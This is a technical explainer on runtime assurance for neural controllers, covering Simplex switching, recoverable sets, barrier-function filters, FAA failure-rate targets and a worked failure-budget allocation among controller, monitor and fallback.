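# Runtime Assurance and the Failure Budget of Neural Controllers

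## What is runtime assurance, and why use it with a neural controller?

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates, without first proving that its main controller is safe. That controller, which is complex, does the normal work, while a simpler component called the monitor keeps checking the state of the machine. When the main controller is leading the machine into danger, a switch transfers control to a simple, trusted fallback. Versions of this arrangement exist in aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots. Many engineers now want to use it with neural controllers, which are trained neural networks that choose the control commands. The rules such a network follows are a large set of numbers produced by training rather than written by a person, and an engineer can learn very little from those numbers about what the machine will do next.

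Engineers use runtime assurance with a neural controller because safety authorities require a lower failure rate than anyone can demonstrate for the controller alone.

### One failure in a billion hours

US rules for large aircraft classify failure conditions by severity. The worst class, "catastrophic", covers conditions that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each of these must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines as about one occurrence per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) or fewer. Engineers calculate this average by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the working life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The limits are looser for less severe classes, about 10⁻⁷ per hour for "hazardous"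 conditions and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

The number has a rather homely origin. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's own systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against that total turned out to be impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

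10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from two rough estimates and a round number. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It does not treat 10⁻⁹ as an accident-rate goal, and a calculation that meets the figure is not enough to satisfy the rule. The rule also prohibits any single failure from leading to a catastrophe, however reliable the part.

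Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, trained a small neural network to fly a simplified model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from near-hover to forward flight. The model has three state variables (airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt) plus random disturbances. Alongside the controller they trained a second network, a certificate, which assigns a number to every state of the aircraft. The number is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the manoeuvre may start and at least 20 wherever the aircraft would be unsafe, and falls on average as the flight goes on. A number with these properties has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, so the aircraft completes the transition safely with probability at least 0.95.

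Training and proof took nearly 23 hours of computing for this three-variable model, and the method divides the state space into cells whose number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Kong and colleagues had set 0.95 as their target, and every simulated flight succeeded, so the controller may be far more reliable than the proof guarantees. But the proof allows up to one failure in twenty transitions. At one transition per flight hour, that is 50 million times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition.

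Strictly, the comparison mixes units, since 0.95 is per manoeuvre and 10⁻⁹ is per hour. Converting between them requires knowing the number of manoeuvres per hour and something about the conditions in which they happen. From here on, we assume every controller figure is already expressed per hour.

Engineers often have little besides testing to verify a neural controller, because formal proof methods do not scale to large, deep networks. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), data specify what a learned component should do, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Testing also takes too long to confirm a very low failure rate. If failures arrive at a constant rate, showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 4.6 billion hours without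 a single failure, which is more than 500,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

### The parts, and an F-16

Runtime assurance gets around the gap because the controller no longer has to meet the target alone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS, a system the air force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, then detected that the jet was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

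Auto GCAS has all the parts of a runtime assurance system. The *plant*, meaning the physical system under control, is the F-16. The pilot fills the role of the *neural controller*, being highly capable but impossible to prove safe in advance. The *monitor* is the part of Auto GCAS that predicts whether a collision is coming. The *fallback controller* performs one manoeuvre, which is to level the wings and pull up, and the *switch* gives it command of the aircraft. The switch has to act while the fallback can still save the plant.

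A neural network can replace the pilot without changes to the rest of the system. The monitor and the fallback don't have to fly the mission well, so they can be simple enough to verify by ordinary methods. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying them gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex.

In the mathematics of Hobbs and colleagues, a correct runtime assurance mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, whatever the main controller does. The quality of the neural network would be irrelevant to safety if the plant behaved exactly as modeled, but real plants deviate from their models. Hobbs and colleagues also write that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety and does not replace having some confidence in the main controller, though they don't quantify how much.

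Runtime assurance came out of industrial and defence computing, well before anyone wanted to fly aircraft with neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factory managers who were afraid to change working software. One line manager blocked a proven improvement because the last attempt to edit the code had stopped the process completely. The usual protection, having several computers vote, made matters worse. If a minority of the computers were upgraded, the others outvoted them, and if the majority were upgraded, any bug in the new software won the vote. Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, which kept a trusted controller alongside the new one and judged the new one by how the plant behaved. To demonstrate it, they balanced an inverted pendulum by computer and invited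 the audience to put bugs into the running control software. The audience's changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the scheme to a process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, described the design as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. The neural controller has since replaced the software upgrade as the risky component, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still propose a Simplex layer as the runtime protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models.

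### The vocabulary of failure

Failure figures come in two kinds, and confusing them leads to wrong calculations. A rate counts events per hour of operation, so it suits something that runs all the time, such as the neural controller. The controller's failure rate λ is how often per hour it would cause the hazard if nothing intervened. A probability on demand suits a part that waits and then has to work when called on, such as an airbag or a monitor. The miss probability m is the probability that the monitor fails to act in time, given that the neural controller is failing. Multiplying a rate by a probability gives another rate, so λ = 10⁻³ per hour and m = 10⁻⁴ give 10⁻⁷ per hour. Multiplying two rates gives a number per hour squared, which has to be multiplied by a length of time to give a rate.

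That length of time matters in practice for a monitor, because a monitor can break without anyone noticing. The FAA calls such a failure latent, and calls the time between confirmations that a part works its exposure time. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a technician tests it every 100 hours. The rate times the exposure time is then 1/1000, which just meets one FAA limit for latent failures. Yet the monitor will be broken for about 1/2000 of the time on average, which alone is five times the m of 10⁻⁴ in the example above.

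Engineers combine these figures in a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An AND gate means that every event below it has to happen, such as the neural controller failing and the monitor missing the failure. An OR gate means that any one event below it is enough, such as that combination or a broken sensor that blinds both controller and monitor. Engineers multiply the figures under an AND gate, which quickly makes the result very small, and add those under an OR gate, which is approximately correct when the figures are small. The largest figure under an OR gate therefore dominates the total. If the AND branch comes to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and the shared sensor failure to 10⁻⁷, the total is about 10⁻⁷, and a better monitor would barely reduce it.

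The multiplication under the AND gate comes with a condition. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and only then is the probability of both equal to the product of their separate probabilities. The rule that always holds uses a conditional probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous situation in 10,000 across a broad set of tests. If it reads the same camera as the neural controller, and the controller fails mostly in fog, then the relevant miss rate is the one in fog, which might be one in ten. The definition of m includes "given that" because the monitor's miss rate when the controller fails can be very different from its average in general testing.

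In its guidance, the FAA counts any set of failures as a "single failure" if the applicant cannot show that they are independent of one another, and no single failure may be catastrophic. An unsupported claim of independence is therefore a bigger problem than a slightly higher failure probability, because the failures of the controller and monitor then count as one and their probabilities cannot be multiplied.

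The type of failure also matters. Hardware faults occur at random as parts wear out or break, and a spare part is a good defence. Design faults are systematic. They are present in every copy from the start and appear whenever a particular input triggers them, so a duplicate of a faulty program fails at the same moment. A neural controller that misjudges certain situations has a design fault in this sense. It still has a failure rate, λ, because those situations occur with some frequency, but the rate depends on the surroundings as much as on the network, and changes if the aircraft flies somewhere foggier. Simplex protects against design faults in the complex controller. It is weaker against physical faults, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex*, because damage can change how the plant responds until the original design no longer fits it.

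Engineers can't measure undiscovered design faults the way they measure bearing wear, so safety standards set levels of rigor for development.

- A **development assurance level** is the grade aviation uses, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for those with no effect on safety. It sets how rigorously engineers must check requirements, design and implementation for errors.
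- An **ASIL**, or Automotive Safety Integrity Level, is the counterpart for cars in ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers derive it from how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the driver could still control it. D is the strictest grade and A the mildest, while QM means that ordinary quality management suffices.

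Neither grade is a measured failure probability for the software, and a good deal of trouble comes from reading it as one.

The monitor can make two kinds of error. It can miss an intervention, leaving a failing controller in charge, or it can raise a false alarm and take control away unnecessarily. Auto GCAS would raise a false alarm if it took over from a pilot who was flying low safely and on purpose. The false-alarm rate φ is the number of false alarms per hour. Making a monitor more cautious usually lowers m and raises φ.

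Runtime assurance is meant to let a neural controller fail more often than the target for the whole system allows. If the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and the monitor misses one controller failure in 10,000, the controller may fail once in 100,000 hours instead of once in a billion, provided the fallback always works and nothing defeats controller and monitor together. The XV-15 proof falls far short of even this looser requirement. With a proven bound of 0.05 failures per hour, the controller would need a monitor that misses no more than one failure in 50 million. This raises the question of how much the other parts can be relied on to help meet the target, and on what evidence.

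## How does a Simplex switch keep the plant safe?

The monitor in a Simplex system only has to make sure that the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe if it took over at the next check. It doesn't have to evaluate how well the neural controller is flying or driving. The states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely make up the *recoverable set*.

Many states that are safe now lie outside the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

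### One decision cycle

The monitor works at regular intervals, and the time between two checks is the decision period τ. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, write the cycle out as an algorithm, which goes roughly like this:

1. The monitor reads the state of the plant, such as its position and speed.
2. The neural controller and the fallback controller each compute a command from that state.
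3. Using a model of the plant, the monitor predicts every state the plant could be in at the end of the period if it followed the neural controller's command. There is usually more than one, because of wind and other disturbances.
4. If all of those states lie in the recoverable set, the plant follows the neural controller's command for one period. If even one lies outside, the plant follows the fallback's command instead.

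Step 3 takes the most work. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to do it. If the model has no randomness, the monitor can simulate a single step and check where the plant ends up. If the model includes disturbances, the monitor can compute a set that is certain to contain every reachable state, which is called reachability analysis. The third way is to ignore the command. The engineer shrinks the recoverable set in advance by the furthest the state could move in one period, and the monitor switches whenever the plant leaves the smaller set. This method takes the least computing but switches earliest, because it treats every command as the worst possible one.

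### The theorem and its proof

The guarantee has a short proof. Call the recoverable set R. It needs two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If the fallback takes over at a state in R, the plant stays safe for the next period and is in R again at the end of it.

The monitor accepts a command only if the plant is certain to stay safe throughout the period and end it in R.

**Theorem.** If the plant starts in R, it stays safe forever, whatever the neural controller does.

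The proof is by induction on the number of periods. By assumption, the plant is in R at the start of the first period. Suppose it is in R at the start of some period. The monitor accepts the neural controller's command only if the command keeps the plant safe during the period and leaves it in R at the end. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts, and the second property of R gives the same result. Either way, the plant is in R when the next period starts, so the same argument applies to every later period.

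No step uses any fact about the neural controller, so the hazard rate is zero however large λ is.

Slagel, White and colleagues proved a version of this theorem at NASA in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, using PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They leave the untrusted controller unspecified. To apply the result to a particular drone, an engineer has to prove three things. First, the drone starts in a safe state that either passes the monitor's test or is suitable for handover to the fallback. Second, while the untrusted controller is in command, the drone stays safe and is in a state suitable for handover whenever the monitor's test fails. Third, the fallback keeps the drone safe after taking over in any such state. Their model also includes the delay between checks, so the proof covers a monitor that detects a problem up to τ late.

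The zero hazard rate depends on four assumptions:

- The monitor knows the true state of the plant. Phan and colleagues assume this, and note that reconstructing a state from incomplete readings is error-prone.
- The plant model is right, meaning that it covers everything the real plant might do, disturbances included.
- Every check finishes on time, and the switch acts on the result at once.
- The fallback is sound, so R really has the second property above. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex simply take a verified fallback and a correct switching rule as given, although producing these is the hard part.

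A correctly built Simplex system can therefore cause the hazard only if one of these assumptions fails. The miss probability m and the fallback failure probability f describe how often that happens when the neural controller needs overriding. The theorem contains no probabilities and doesn't help estimate m or f.

The requirement to end each period in R also matters more than it may seem. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) came close to replacing it with a prediction a few seconds ahead, for a simulated racing car with a neural controller. They ran two monitors. The first used conditions proved in advance to check that the car could still reach its next waypoint at an acceptable speed. The second used reachability analysis to check that the car wouldn't hit an obstacle or leave the track within a short horizon. Small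 disturbances kept making the first check fail without endangering the car, so they let the fallback intervene only when the second, short-term check failed.

This reduces interventions, but the guarantee covers only the predicted period. A car can avoid collisions for the next second but already be unable to brake in time to prevent a later one. Lin and colleagues reduce this risk by storing a recent state that passed both checks and having the fallback steer towards it. However, they search for these states by sampling, so they may not find one.

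### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance d away. The neural controller can accelerate by at most a. The fallback only brakes, with deceleration b. A car braking from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the recoverable set is the set of states with d ≥ v²/(2b).

The monitor can't wait until d equals the braking distance, because it won't look again for another τ seconds. In that time the neural controller might accelerate as hard as it can. The car would then travel vτ + aτ²/2 and reach a speed of v + aτ, and it would have to brake from that higher speed. The neural controller may therefore keep control only if

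d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

For v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), a = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s, the right-hand side is 2.0 + 0.015 + 34.34, or about 36.4 m. Braking at once would take 33.3 m. The car needs about 3 m of extra room because it travels 2 m between checks and might gain speed that adds another 1 m to its braking distance.

These numbers illustrate the induction. Suppose the car is 36.36 m from the obstacle and the monitor lets the neural controller continue, which then accelerates fully. At the next check the car is 34.34 m away and moving at 20.3 m/s. The test now fails, so the fallback brakes. Stopping from 20.3 m/s takes 34.34 m, so the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. A real design would add a buffer, partly because the car would need more than 50 m to stop on a wet road that allowed only 4 m/s² of braking.

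The formula assumes full acceleration, so a monitor that checks the neural controller's next command can allow a somewhat shorter distance. If the command is to hold a steady speed, 35.3 m is enough, and if it is to brake fully, 33.3 m is enough. A slower monitor, with τ = 0.5 s, raises the distance required by the formula to 48.9 m.

Slagel and colleagues studied a similar case, in which one drone follows another and has to keep a minimum gap. While doing the proof, they discovered they had to require that the time between checks not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. Their printed formula for the switching distance can't be quite right, because it gives a shorter distance when the time between checks is longer, and a follower that is closing in needs more room the longer the delay.

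### Finding the recoverable set

The recoverable set for the braking car takes one line of algebra, but for most plants it is much harder to compute. The largest set that any controller could keep safe is called the viability kernel, and computing it is intractable for complicated plants with many state variables. Engineers settle for a smaller set that they can prove is safe. A set that is too small causes unnecessary switching, but it still keeps the plant safe. There are three common ways to find a provably safe set.

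**Lyapunov ellipsoids.** A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, rather like energy, that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If the plant starts with a value below c, it can never climb above c. For a plant whose state x changes at the rate Ax under the fallback, the function can take the form xᵀPx, and the recoverable set is an ellipsoid:

R = {x : xᵀPx ≤ c}, where P is positive definite and AᵀP + PA is negative definite

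The second condition makes the value fall, and the engineer picks c small enough that the region where the value is at most c contains no unsafe state. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a weight on a damped spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂², which falls at the rate 0.2x₁² + 2x₂². With c = 1, the region is an ellipse that fits inside the square of allowed states and covers about 69% of it. Some states in the remaining 31% are also recoverable, but this ellipse can't be used to prove it.

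Checking whether a state lies in an ellipsoid takes almost no time. But the true recoverable set of a nonlinear plant can be lopsided or curved, so an ellipsoid that fits inside it may leave much of it out.

**Backward reachability.** Here the engineer starts from a small set B in which the fallback can obviously keep the plant safe forever, such as a car at a standstill or an aeroplane flying in a clear circle. The recoverable set then includes every state from which the fallback reaches B safely within a time T:

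R = {x : x_b(t) is safe for all t from 0 to T, and x_b(T) lies in B}

where x_b(t) is the state after t seconds of fallback control, starting from x. An engineer can compute this set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from one predicted state at a time and never compute the whole set.

With T = 0 the recoverable set is just B, and a longer T enlarges it, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains in a review of such methods. But a longer prediction needs more computing, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it also becomes more sensitive to noise. They mention a smaller problem too, which is that a simulation checks the plant only at separate instants and so doesn't strictly prove that it was safe in between. Engineers can address this with finer time steps or a safety margin. *SafeSpace* (2026), a method for combining several recoverable sets, assumes that checking at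 the sampled instants is enough.

**Barrier functions.** A barrier function h is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It leads to a rule about which commands are acceptable:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes when the plant is in state x and receives command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h may fall quickly well inside the set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary, so the plant can't cross it. It is hard to find an h for which the actuators can always deliver an acceptable command. For example, a car that can brake at only 6 m/s² can't follow a rule that requires braking at 9 m/s².

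### Classic Simplex and Neural Simplex

In classic Simplex, the fallback stays in control after a switch until a person re-enables the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues call such a switch latched. The switch in Auto GCAS, the F-16 system, is latched only temporarily and returns control once the jet is on a course clear of the ground. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the monitor's test passes again, which can make control flip rapidly between the two controllers. This flipping, called chatter, wears out actuators.

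Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle that starts at rest 1.75 units from a wall and whose main controller always accelerates towards it. The vehicle could accelerate and brake at 1 unit, and the monitor checked it ten times a second. The switch let the vehicle accelerate fully at first and then changed to full braking, which has to start roughly halfway to the wall. The simulation confirms the logic for a plant that matches its model exactly, but it doesn't measure how often a real system would fail.

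Phan and colleagues wanted the neural controller to improve before it regained control. Their Neural Simplex design makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it, to prevent chatter, or rapid switching back and forth. The monitor can simulate the neural controller for several steps and return control only if no new switch would follow, or it can wait until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. They used the distance rule for a small simulated rover that drives between obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away at the next step. The neural controller gets control back when that distance is at least 0.81 m.

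The exact return rule doesn't affect safety as long as the monitor's ordinary test passes at the moment of return. Slagel and colleagues have a machine-checked version of the theorem that allows switching back, and it adds only this condition to their other three.

While the fallback drives, the neural controller keeps computing commands that nothing carries out. A training algorithm penalises each command that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set, and rewards progress towards the target. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback had to take over in 456, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its fallback on 1,000 starting points:

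| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Left the recoverable set | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, apparently because the updates came from situations the rover actually got into.

A second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once delivered, so the fallback can only turn the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without the fallback, the system left the recoverable set in all 1,000 runs with the original network and in none with the retrained one.

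These improvements are large, but they start from a low baseline. Eight failures in 1,000 runs is still far above the rate an aviation target would allow, and the rover was tested on the same obstacles it trained on. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. The monitor and fallback still provide nearly all of the safety.

Phan and colleagues' most useful finding for a failure budget may come from a side experiment in which they trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum. Some networks trained with a fallback that corrected every bad command, and learned only from the corrected commands. Others received a penalty for each bad command. When tested without protection, the networks trained on corrections left the recoverable set in all 1,000 runs, and the penalised networks did so in none. A network trained only on safe commands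 gets no information about which commands are dangerous, so training behind a monitor can produce a controller that looks fine in operation but has a very poor λ.

### Black-Box Simplex

Every design described so far needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by having the monitor check the fallback's plan during operation.

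In each cycle the neural controller outputs one command. The fallback, which can itself be a neural network, extends this command into a sequence meant to bring the plant to safety. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the sequence keeps the plant safe forever, for example by ending with the car parked at the roadside, the monitor stores it and the plant carries out its first command. If the sequence fails the check or the check takes too long, the plant carries out the next command of the last sequence that passed.

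The safety proof is again an induction. At the start, the monitor holds a sequence of commands that is safe forever. After the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is still safe forever. The monitor replaces it only with another sequence that is safe forever. So the plant always has a safe plan available, even if both controllers are faulty. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the neural controller stays in control throughout if it only issues recoverable commands and the fallback and monitor always find and accept a safe sequence when there is one.

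The design was tested in two kinds of simulation. In one, 12 robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side while staying more than 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In the other, groups of F-16s had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart while crossing a circle up to 90,000 feet wide. Their fallback was made from neural networks originally developed for encounters between two aircraft.

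| Aircraft | Closest approach using the networks directly | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft result is an improvement even though the jets flew closer together, because the networks had turned them much further off course than necessary.

A margin of half a foot leaves no room for modelling error, and timing would be a problem too. The software simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, and the system made a decision every two seconds. One laptop simulating all 15 jets in turn could therefore look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Spreading the work over several processors would help. The robots were far easier to handle. With seven of them, a check that allowed for sensor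 error or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

With Black-Box Simplex, the fallback no longer needs a proof, but the monitor has to do much more, and all of that work depends on the plant model. So part of the fallback's share of the failure budget moves to the monitor.

### Filters that change the command

Hobbs and colleagues describe another design, the active set invariance filter, which adjusts the neural controller's command instead of replacing it. In each cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

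choose u to minimise ‖u − u_neural‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter outputs the acceptable command closest to the one the neural controller issued, so a command that is already acceptable passes through unchanged.

For the car in the earlier example, h can be the distance to spare, d − v²/(2b). If α(h) = kh for some constant k, the rule becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

u ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

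With k = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter still allows the full 3 m/s² of acceleration when the car is 63 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it allows 2 m/s². At 50 m it makes the car brake at 1 m/s², and at 33.3 m it makes it brake fully. A Simplex switch would do nothing until about 36 m and then brake as hard as possible. Raising k to 10 makes the filter act almost as late as the switch, because it then starts limiting acceleration at about 36 m.

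In Hobbs and colleagues' simulation of the vehicle and the wall, the filter intervened more gradually than the switch and kept slightly further from the limit. They consider smoothness the filter's main advantage and say it eliminates chatter. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter among the filter's main faults, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both may be right, because the filter's output changes smoothly with the state for an exact model, but a real sensor can make the measured state jump.

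A more serious objection is that the optimisation problem may have no solution, because two safety rules conflict or the actuators are too weak. The solver may also fail to finish in time. Hobbs and colleagues show that a solution always exists if h describes a set that the actuators can keep the plant inside, but they still recommend a fallback controller in case the solver finds none.

### Enlarging and repairing the set

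A larger recoverable set lets the neural controller do more without weakening the theorem, and much of the research in 2025 and 2026 has focused on finding larger sets.

Several methods start from backward reachability. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a larger starting set B together with a controller that keeps the plant inside it. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that a different controller can bring the plant to B. An engineer can then choose an aggressive controller to reach B and a steady one to stay there.

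*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) describes a way to enlarge the set while the plant is running. Normally the monitor has to predict the fallback's entire path to B. In this method, it stores chains of small regions along paths it has already proved to lead there. A later prediction can stop as soon as it enters one of these regions, so the full journey to B can last much longer than any single prediction. Uzun and Daş prove that the enlarged set keeps the property the theorem needs, provided the plant follows its equations exactly. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter prediction than the standard method needed.

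Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the known set only when a command from the neural controller would take the plant outside it. The monitor then immediately tries to prove that the fallback could keep the plant safe from the new state. If it succeeds, it permanently adds that state and the states around it to the set. If the fallback can't keep the plant safe, a repair procedure looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known set, and adds this sequence to the fallback as a patch. In their small worked example, a quantity has to stay between −3 and 8, and the initial proof covers only −1 to 2. One new proof extends the upper limit to 4, and two repairs extend it to 6 and then to 8.

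The method was also tested on simulated racing cars on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap needed many new proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each. Over 15,000 cycles, when each proof had to cover only a small extension, 2,945 proofs succeeded and the fallback intervened 123 times. With extensions four times as wide, only 803 proofs succeeded and the fallback intervened 268 times, because the wider attempts failed more often.

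An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds and a new proof up to a second, which may be too long for a moving car. The monitor can use the fallback in the meantime and add the proof later. Repair took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator before the system goes into use. Their model also assumes the car can change speed instantly. The fallback keeps the car safe mainly by stopping, which is much easier under this assumption than on a real track.

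Jäger and colleagues do the computationally demanding work in advance. They first prove that the fallback is stable in a small core region, then use reachability analysis to find further states from which it safely reaches the core. They repeat this for different operating conditions and for several fallback controllers. During operation, the monitor combines the results that apply to the current conditions, and it can switch from one fallback to another if that speeds recovery. They tested the system in simulation and on a real wheeled robot whose neural controller had learned by imitating another controller. The robot stayed safe, even when they injected faults. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, so an engineer who relies on the theorem's timing assumption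 would want a proven upper limit as well as a measured one.

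## How is the failure budget divided among controller, monitor and fallback?

Under the Simplex theorem, the hazard rate is zero if the state estimate, plant model, timing and fallback are all perfect. In a real system each of them sometimes fails, so engineers set T, the highest tolerable hazard rate for the function, and give each kind of failure a share of it. This divided limit is the failure budget.

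### The budget formula

The formula follows from a small fault tree with the hazard at the top and an OR gate with three branches below it.

In the first branch, the neural controller fails and the monitor misses the failure. The controller fails λ times per hour and the monitor misses a fraction m of those failures, so this branch contributes λm failures per hour.

In the second, the fallback takes over and fails to keep the plant safe. It takes over whenever the monitor catches a real failure, which happens λ(1 − m) times per hour, or raises a false alarm, which happens φ times per hour. The fallback fails in a fraction f of these takeovers, so the contribution is (λ(1 − m) + φ)f.

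The last branch is the common-cause rate s, for events such as a broken shared sensor that defeat controller and monitor together. Adding the branches gives the condition that the design has to meet:

λm + (λ(1 − m) + φ)f + s ≤ T

Here m is conditional on the neural controller failing, as in the earlier fog example. If the monitor misses one in ten failures in fog, m can be as low as 3×10⁻⁵ only if fog accounts for at most 3 in 10,000 of the controller's failures. Whether engineers may estimate λ and m separately and then multiply them is a large question of its own.

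The fallback's failure probability f is also conditional on the situations in which the fallback has to take over. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) simulated a mobile phone network with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified fallback. An attacker's devices added genuine traffic to one cell. The network stayed within its safe limits with up to 2 additional sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor measured the traffic correctly and switched to the fallback when it should have, but the fallback could not handle the load. This failure counts toward f in the budget, and a better monitor would not have prevented it.

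### A worked allocation

Take a target of T = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the FAA's limit for "hazardous" conditions, and suppose the parts have these figures:

| Quantity | Value | In words |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 10⁻³ per hour | the controller fails once in 1,000 hours |
| m | 3×10⁻⁵ | the monitor misses 3 failures in 100,000 |
| φ | 10⁻² per hour | one false alarm in 100 hours |
| f | 3×10⁻⁶ | the fallback fails 3 times in a million |
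| s | 3×10⁻⁸ per hour | one common-cause event in 33 million hours |

The first branch comes to 10⁻³ × 3×10⁻⁵ = 3×10⁻⁸ per hour. The fallback takes over about 0.011 times per hour, or once every 91 hours, so the second branch comes to 0.011 × 3×10⁻⁶ = 3.3×10⁻⁸ per hour. Adding s brings the total to 9.3×10⁻⁸ per hour, which leaves 7% of the budget unused. The neural controller on its own would cause the hazard about 10,000 times as often.

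Ten of every eleven takeovers are false alarms, so a tenfold better controller would barely reduce the demand on the fallback. Even a perfect controller, with λ = 0, would leave a hazard rate of 6×10⁻⁸ per hour, half from the fallback failing after false alarms and half from common causes.

Changing one input at a time by a factor of ten gives these totals, in failures per hour:

| Input changed | Ten times worse | Ten times better |
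|---|---|---|
| λ | 3.9×10⁻⁷ | 6.3×10⁻⁸ |
| m | 3.6×10⁻⁷ | 6.6×10⁻⁸ |
| φ | 3.6×10⁻⁷ | 6.6×10⁻⁸ |
| f | 3.9×10⁻⁷ | 6.3×10⁻⁸ |
| s | 3.6×10⁻⁷ | 6.6×10⁻⁸ |

If any single input is ten times worse than planned, the system reaches nearly four times its limit. But improving any one input removes only about a third of the risk, because the other two branches stay roughly the same.

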